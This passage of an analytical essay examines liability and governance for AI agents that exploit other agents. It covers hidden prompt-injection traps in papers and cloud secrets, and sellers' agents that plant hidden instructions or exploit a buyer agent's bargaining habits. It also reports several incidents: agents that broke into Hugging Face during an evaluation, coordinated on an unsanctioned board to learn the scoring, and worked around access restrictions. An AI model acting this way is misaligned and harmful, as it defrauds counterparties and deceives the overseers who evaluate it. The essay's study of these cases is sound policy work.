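Computer crime laws assume that someone acted intentionally. A person who plants an instruction is responsible for what the agent then does, much as someone who sets a dog on a neighbour is. If the agent attacks without such an instruction, prosecutors have difficulty showing intent, as they do when an agent empties a lending contract unasked. Lack of intent is less of an obstacle in civil cases, where the question is often whether someone took reasonable care.

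The first large test concerns OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026) reported that by the end of September OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question. California also sued on 16 November, alleging, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That allegation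 does not require anyone at OpenAI to have wanted the break-in, and it will be easier to make against any company whose agents do something similar now.

Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause. This seems right, because a company that profits from an agent's independence should not be able to use that independence as an excuse, but it should not have to pay for every accident that happens after the agent acts.

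Ordinary commercial agents raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a seller tells its agent to win as many sales as possible, and the agent starts adding hidden instructions to its offers. The seller did not plan this, but it could easily have prohibited hidden text in offers and checked for it. A court could fairly find the seller careless if it did neither, and certainly if it kept the money after a buyer complained.

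### Traps for AI readers

Hidden text can also protect whoever plants it. In 2026, ICML hid instructions in submitted papers for any AI system reading them to include particular phrases in the review. ICML used the phrases to identify reviewers who had used language models after agreeing not to, and it rejected nearly 500 papers that those reviewers had submitted themselves.

In *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Schneier describes a defence against AI hacking agents. Researchers at the security company Tracebit placed text beside passwords and other secrets stored on Amazon's cloud service. The text contains a request that the intruder's model is trained to refuse, and the model often shuts down altogether.

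The technique is the same as the job applicant's, and in each case someone hides the text on purpose. Spader treated Elliott's concealment as evidence of malice, since Elliott could have raised his concerns about AI in visible text. But a trap has to be hidden to work, so concealment alone cannot be what makes the applicant's trick wrong.

One difference is that the conference's phrases marked a review without changing its verdict on the paper, while the applicant's text changes the verdict in the applicant's favour. ICML made the same distinction in 2025, when it accepted hidden text meant only to detect AI use. The Waseda professor said that hidden requests for praise would expose lazy reviewers, but a request for an unusual word would have exposed them equally well without improving anyone's chances. Elliott's claim to have been conducting an audit fails for the same reason.

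That difference does not cover Tracebit's text, which stops the agent instead of only leaving a mark. The owner benefits even if nobody learns that the trap worked. But the only benefit is that passwords the intruder had no right to read stay secret, while an applicant has no comparable right to a place on the shortlist. The deciding factor is whether the person who plants the text is protecting something they are entitled to or obtaining something that others should decide about freely.

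Whether hidden text is legitimate also depends on what its readers have agreed to. ICML's reviewers had agreed not to use AI and then used it. If the conference had allowed AI, the same text would have interfered with honest work. Courts and employers rarely promise litigants and applicants not to use AI, so Elliott had no such rule to enforce. Anyone setting a trap should therefore first make sure that a rule exists and that readers know about it, though readers don't need to know where the trap is.

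Traps can also catch innocent reviewers. Screen readers may read hidden text aloud, and a blind reviewer might in good faith follow a hidden request to use a particular phrase. Bush and Gray note that invisible text layers can have legitimate purposes, including accessibility, so they advise treating hidden text as a reason to look more closely. Conference organisers should treat a telltale phrase the same way and ask the reviewer about it before rejecting anything.

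The line between legitimate and illegitimate instructions is hardest to draw for website owners who dislike shopping agents. Text that makes an agent leave the site does its principal little harm beyond a lost visit, although a visible notice would be fairer. Text that makes the agent pay double is effectively theft, even if the site's terms prohibit agents. Text that makes it delete its principal's files is retaliation, and the US rule on damage by transmission has no exception for owners who believe they were defending themselves.

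## Which norms should govern agents that exploit agents

A seller who hides commands in a product page has few defenders. It is harder to say what a seller's agent may do when the buyer's agent simply bargains badly. For policy exploitation, where one agent builds a strategy around another's flaw, the protection that Reid and colleagues recommend depends on how much governance the two sides share. Their August 2026 study distinguishes three tiers:

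- Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations send agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and accept common rules.
- In open environments, agents meet unknown counterparties and no authority sets rules for them all.

Reid and colleagues list policy exploitation only under federated governance. Leaving it out of the singular tier makes sense, since a company whose own agents exploit each other can fix both. But they count a division or even a team as an organisation if it has its own authority, so two departments in the same company whose agents compete for one budget can belong to the federated tier.

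At that tier, they divide the controls among three places. The organisation that deploys an agent can require a person to approve any irreversible or high-value deal. The shared agreement can set standards of conduct, name arbitrators, specify what counts as evidence and allow time to cancel. The shared technical systems can enforce promises automatically, record how each agent has behaved, and let an agent prove a claim, such as that it has enough money, without revealing its bank balance.

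These controls target deceptive bargaining in general, and several do little against policy exploitation. Proof of funds stops an agent from lying about its money, but an agent can exploit another without lying. A record of past conduct helps only if victims notice the exploitation, and in Anthropic's office market the people with weaker agents showed no clear sign of noticing. Human approval would catch one absurd purchase of a lorry but not thousands of small overpayments. Standards of conduct could address the problem directly, but Reid and colleagues let the parties decide what those standards should require when one agent discovers another's flaw.

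They offer no control specific to this failure in open environments. They advise organisations to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. An organisation can give its agent a narrow task and few powers, or have it look for counterparties that follow the same voluntary standards. It can also cap what the agent may stake with strangers and hire testers to play a hostile counterparty. This is sensible advice for a possible victim, but it doesn't settle what an agent may do to a counterparty whose owner ignored it.

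### Five possible rules

Judges, scholars and developers have suggested partial answers, mostly for people or simpler programs. Their ideas lead to five rules an agent could follow.

The most permissive norm is a break-in rule, under which an agent may use any weakness as long as it does not get past a security barrier or take control of the other agent. This rule is a reconstruction that extends the reasoning behind "code is law" from smart contracts to bargaining agents. Its main attraction is clarity, because software can check whether it is about to use somebody else's password far more reliably than it can guess what a stranger wants. Buyers would not have to fear a seller cancelling a real bargain, and owners would have a strong reason to fix their systems.

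But the break-in rule would encourage an arms race. Hadfield and Koh point out that one type of agent may outcompete another partly by exploiting it. Developers could then advertise their agents' skill at exploiting popular rivals, and people would have to keep paying for stronger agents just to avoid losing money.

An honest-input rule would allow genuine offers, purchases and sales but forbid false ones. US spoofing law makes roughly this distinction for orders, and Anthropic's guidance to its models is close to it for negotiations. The rule protects information that everyone in a market uses, and it still allows hard bargaining. It could reasonably ban bluffs between agents even where people are allowed to bluff, since an agent might take a bluff literally.

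Real actions can also mislead, as Norwegian regulators insist, and many exploiters don't need to say anything false. For example, an agent that always accepts the first proposal will lose money to sellers who simply make their offers faster.

A plain-objection rule would stop an agent from profiting from a response that the other principal would obviously reject as a mistake. James Grimmelmann proposed a similar rule for access to computers, and Lord Mance proposed one for trading programs. Article 8 of the UN's model law contains a version for automated contracts. The rule applies to absurd results however the exploiter produced them, and it doesn't affect ordinary deals. AI agents could also follow it more easily than older programs. B2C2's program could not recognise that a price 250 times too high must be an error, but a developer can instruct a language model to stop and ask when a price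 looks wrong.

People who do badly in a negotiation often object to the result afterwards, so a rule on exploiting agents' mistakes has to distinguish a mistake from a poor bargain. This is particularly hard with AI agents. Timber Hill could compare its trading robot's behaviour with what it had wanted the code to do, but the owner of an agent that learned to bargain from examples may never have decided how it should respond to a given offer.

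Under a report-or-return rule, an agent that discovers a flaw must tell the owner or hand back what it gained. This rule is also a reconstruction. Judge Tønder thought the Norwegian day traders should have told the financial supervisor about the robot, and Lord Mance would have made an innocent trader return a windfall, but neither argued for a general duty. Agents could meet such a duty more easily than people can, because they can send a standard message in a moment. Owners would learn about faults they might otherwise never find.

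But a trader who had spent months studying a robot would get nothing for the work unless the owner paid a reward. Reports could also be dishonest. A shop could tell its rivals that their low prices were errors, hoping the rivals would raise them.

Finally, a platform rule would let agents do whatever the marketplace's rules allow. Reid and colleagues' advice on standards of conduct leans toward this approach. A platform can see both sides of a deal and fit its rules to the market, for instance by allowing bluffs over used cars but not over medicines. It can also change the rules when a new trick appears. But a platform that earns a commission on every sale may not mind if buyers overpay, and people who never joined it have no say in its rules. Many platforms also have no relevant rule, and agents in an open environment may not be dealing through a platform at all.

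### Four cases

The Norwegian robot, Coscia's spoofing and Mango Markets are real tests of these rules. A fourth test is hypothetical. A shopping agent rejects any seller's first two offers and accepts the third if it is within its £150 budget. A seller's agent works this out from earlier sales and offers it headphones for £300, then £250, then £140. The shopping agent pays £140, though the headphones cost £80 elsewhere. The seller would have honoured any of the three offers, and its agent said nothing false.

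| | Norwegian robot | Coscia | Mango Markets | Third-offer shopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in rule | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Honest-input rule | Allows, unless buying only to move a price counts as false | Forbids | Unclear | Allows |
| Plain-objection rule | Probably forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids at £140, allows at £85 |
| Report-or-return rule | Requires a report or repayment | Does not apply, as there was no flaw | Requires a report or repayment | Requires a report or a refund |
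| Platform rule | Unclear, though the exchange halted trading | Forbids, under exchanges' current rules | Allows, as there were no terms of service | Depends on the marketplace |

The break-in rule would have let Coscia carry on, which is a strong reason to reject it, since his victims were reacting sensibly and had no easy way to protect themselves. The report-or-return rule would not have covered him either, because the programs he misled had no fault for him to report. The report-or-return rule could therefore only supplement a rule against false signals.

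In the Norwegian case, the honest-input rule is lenient because every purchase was real. The plain-objection rule is stricter because, after a few rounds, the traders must have known that the robot was doing something its owner had not thought through. The traders' best defense is Judge Webster's point that an owner may accept such losses, but they could have asked whether this owner did.

The honest-input rule is hard to apply to Mango Markets. Eisenberg's purchases of the token were real, and the exchanges reported its price correctly, but he also traded with himself through two accounts, which resembles a wash sale. Whether his inputs count as genuine depends on whether one focuses on the purchases or the self-trading. The plain-objection rule avoids this problem, because no depositor would knowingly have lent money against collateral whose price the borrower had just inflated.

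In the shopping agent case, the seller's agent neither lies nor breaks into anything, so the case depends entirely on the bargain. At £85, the buyer has a slightly poor deal and should have to keep it. At £140, the buyer has paid 75 per cent more than the usual price, and the seller's agent asked for that much only because it could predict that the buyer's agent would accept a third offer. The seller could object that careless human shoppers who overpay by as much get no refund, but those shoppers have at least decided that the headphones are worth £140, and nobody made that decision here.

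A refund therefore seems fair at £140, but the plain-objection rule does not specify the price at which a poor deal becomes a mistake. A marketplace could set that threshold, for example by requiring buyers to personally confirm any price more than a quarter above the usual one.

Rules that cover only the two parties also fail to protect anyone else. In simulations by Rocher and colleagues, a firm could steer a rival's pricing program towards high prices that benefited both firms at their customers' expense. The honest-input and plain-objection rules both allow this, because the prices were real and the rival's owner would welcome the profit. Protecting customers would take a separate rule against harming people outside the deal, much as Judge Tønder wanted to protect investors who relied on the robot's false prices.

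### What developers tell their models

Some developers already publish rules for how their models should treat other people's agents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, distinguishes Claude's principals from other participants in a conversation, such as an AI agent negotiating for somebody else. Under these rules, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation" without representing that party's interests.

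That passage concerns humans, but the document adds that Claude should keep the same core values when dealing with other AI systems. Claude should be courteous to agents that are courteous in return, but it does not have to follow their instructions and may be suspicious of agents that are clearly acting with ill intent.

This guidance is close to the honest-input rule. It is less clear on whether Claude may charge the third-offer shopper £140. The word "considerate" suggests restraint, but the advice not to represent the other side suggests that the shopper's owner should look after the shopper's interests. The guidance may also not cover every agent a trader could use, because Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

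The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists as a risk that third parties may mislead the model, for instance with malicious instructions hidden in a website. OpenAI's remedy is to have the model carefully follow the chain of command, which ranks the people entitled to instruct it. This protects the model's own user from exploiters, but limiting what the model may do to other people's agents takes a different kind of rule.

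Developers who add such limits may face complaints from their customers. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that developers should train an agent to be loyal to its principal except where an action would break the law. It criticises a developer whose own definition of harmlessness limits that loyalty, because the user then loses some of the benefit of the agent's work. On this view, a seller's agent that settles for £90 when it could lawfully have got £140 has failed its principal.

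The complaint is much weaker if the seller knew about the limit in advance. A shop that hires a salesperson known to point out customers' mistakes has little reason to object when the salesperson does so. Developers could answer most of the complaint by publishing what their agents will do when they discover an obvious error. Principals who want a more ruthless agent could then look elsewhere, and the law would have to deal with those agents.

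### Agents that obey the law by design

An agent that is loyal up to the limits of the law needs to know where those limits are. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on designing AI systems to comply with the law. One approach is to have an agent follow the rules that would bind a human in its place, whether or not those rules legally apply to AI. Such an agent would not make fraudulent claims when marketing a product, for example. Kolt and colleagues favour law as a source of rules because, in a democracy, public institutions make it openly and are accountable for it, whereas private companies write most of the rules that developers now use in training. They present law as a minimum that other rules should supplement.

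The designer of a law-abiding agent must choose which country's law it follows and how it interprets that law. The Norwegian case shows that both choices can change which trades the agent makes. An agent that followed the statute's wording literally would refuse to trade as the day traders did, but it would also refuse to split up a large order. An agent that interpreted the statute by its purpose could reach either the majority's conclusion or the dissent's. The majority's reservation would not help an agent in the US, where a different statute applies.

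Another problem is that the law is unsettled. No court has yet decided whether Eisenberg manipulated the price of Mango's token, so an agent that refuses only what is clearly illegal might have taken the $110 million. Refusing whenever the law is doubtful would have prevented that, but it would also mean turning down a lot of harmless business.

Requiring agents to obey the law would probably not protect the third-offer shopper, because charging £140 for headphones is generally legal. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) warns about trading bots that follow the letter of financial regulations while violating the spirit of market rules. Such a bot does what its operator wants and still harms other people. Interpreting laws by their purpose would help only where a relevant law exists.

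Kolt and colleagues also acknowledge that human concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems. The US spoofing statute, for example, depends on whether a trader means to cancel an order. A designer could instead set a rule about conduct, such as never cancelling a large order because somebody has begun to fill it. That rule would have prohibited the most incriminating feature of Coscia's programs. An agent under pressure to make money might still find another way to keep its large orders from trading, so the designer would also have to check how many of those orders other traders filled.

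### Identity, records and binding promises

These rules have little force against an agent that can change its identity. If a marketplace bans an agent for exploiting others, its owner can register it again under a new name. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social platform for agents. An owner with many agents can also have them praise one another, which makes their reputation scores worthless.

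As one remedy, Hadfield and Koh discuss requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to an identified person or company, who would answer for what it does. Companies already have to register before they can sue or be sued, which makes others more willing to deal with them. Technical standards for agent credentials exist, but according to Reid and colleagues, no widely trusted body issues the credentials. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled by giving websites free, automated security certificates. Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because everyone who might rely on it has to be told.

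If agents had lasting identities, platforms could keep records of their past conduct, but it is not obvious how long those records should last. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist permanently. Trading partners can punish bad behaviour only if they know about it, but long records can drive too much business to the few agents that have them. A permanent record makes even less sense if the developer has since corrected the agent with an update. It would be fairer to attach the record to the principal, who decides whether to install the update and how to instruct the agent.

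Binding promises address a different problem, agents that agree to cooperate and then don't. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could solve it by negotiating their own contracts. Two copies of the same model had to cross a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each square. One player started with red chips and the other with blue, so they often needed each other's help. A player who reached the far corner scored 20 points, plus five for every chip left over. In one version, the players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced these promises.

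Wyse and colleagues then let the players agree on a contract before the first move. In one form, a program transferred the promised chips, and a player who did not have enough chips scored zero. In another, the contract was in ordinary language, and a separate model read the whole negotiation at each turn to decide whether the contract covered the move. They found that such contracts can improve cooperation more than ordinary trading does.

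Contracts of this kind make promises harder to break, but an agent can still make a foolish promise. On half of the 80 boards, one player could reach the goal alone while the other needed help, and the stronger player could use a contract to lock the weaker one into bad terms. Writing the contracts in ordinary language also creates a new way to exploit them, because each side writes part of the text that the judging model reads and could try to plant an instruction in it.

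Two of the controls that Reid and colleagues recommend also conflict, because a smart contract that makes a promise binding makes an exploited bargain harder to cancel. A platform that wants both would have to build the cancellation period into the contract. The owner of the third-offer shopper could then have a day to notice the £140 charge, after which the seller could rely on the sale. A day would be too long in a market where prices change every second, which is one reason a single rule for all platforms is unlikely to work.

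### When nobody chose the tactic

Suppose the seller had told its agent only to maximise profit, and the agent discovered the third-offer habit by itself. Models already do similar things without being asked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw or worked around access restrictions, with minimal real-world impact.

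Legal responsibility for such conduct is difficult to assign. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up founder who leaves market research, a prototype and an investor pitch to unsupervised AI agents. One agent may breach a website's terms while collecting data, and another may exaggerate the company's prospects. A human who did these things could be liable, but the agents are not legal persons, and it is hard to hold the founder liable for what the agents did on their own.

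Even when a court can hold somebody liable, that liability falls on the responsible person after the act, and the agent experiences no consequence (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The problem grows when an agent creates further agents, because one person then has to supervise them all. A fine can still give the principal a reason to change the system, but the principal has to be able to find the tactic and remove it, which is much harder with a trained model than with Timber Hill's pricing rule.

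Making principals liable for everything their agents do would be simple, but Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent. They also consider making agents legal persons with their own assets, which a court could seize. Owners would then have a reason to leave their agents with almost no money, so the law would have to require a minimum deposit or insurance.

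Taking back a gain is easier than punishing someone for it. A court or platform could order the seller to refund £60 without deciding what anyone intended, and the seller would still have sold the headphones at the usual price. The plain-objection and report-or-return rules can both work this way. The honest-input rule is harder to enforce in an order book, because a large order that a trader means to keep looks exactly like one the trader means to cancel.

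Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, can already fine people for negligent manipulation. A firm that never checks how many of its large orders its trading agent cancels would be a reasonable target for such a fine, even if nobody there wanted the agent to spoof.

Where a law still requires intent, investigators can run the same agent again, which they cannot do with a human suspect. Reid and colleagues describe tests that change one stated condition, such as whether anyone is monitoring the agent, and keep everything else the same. To adapt this method to spoofing, investigators could put the agent in a simulated market where other programs ignore large orders, give it time to learn this, and see whether it still places them. If the agent stops, it probably placed the earlier orders to provoke a reaction.

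Testing the agent would take many runs, because its choices vary, and the firm would need to have kept the version that made the trades. The agent may also behave differently if it detects the test. Above all, the result would show what the orders were for, but not what anyone at the firm knew.

Reid and colleagues want each organisation to sign a log of its own agents' actions, so that investigators can reconstruct a deal from both sides' logs. A signature shows only that the organisation stands by its log, which may still be wrong. But if the log includes the reports that managers received, investigators can use it to establish when those managers learned what the agent was doing.

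Whether someone goes to prison for an agent's orders should depend on what they knew about those orders. If Coscia had asked an agent only to make a profit and it had come up with the same orders, he would have had a good defence on the first day, but a much worse one after ten weeks of reports showing that almost none of his large orders traded.
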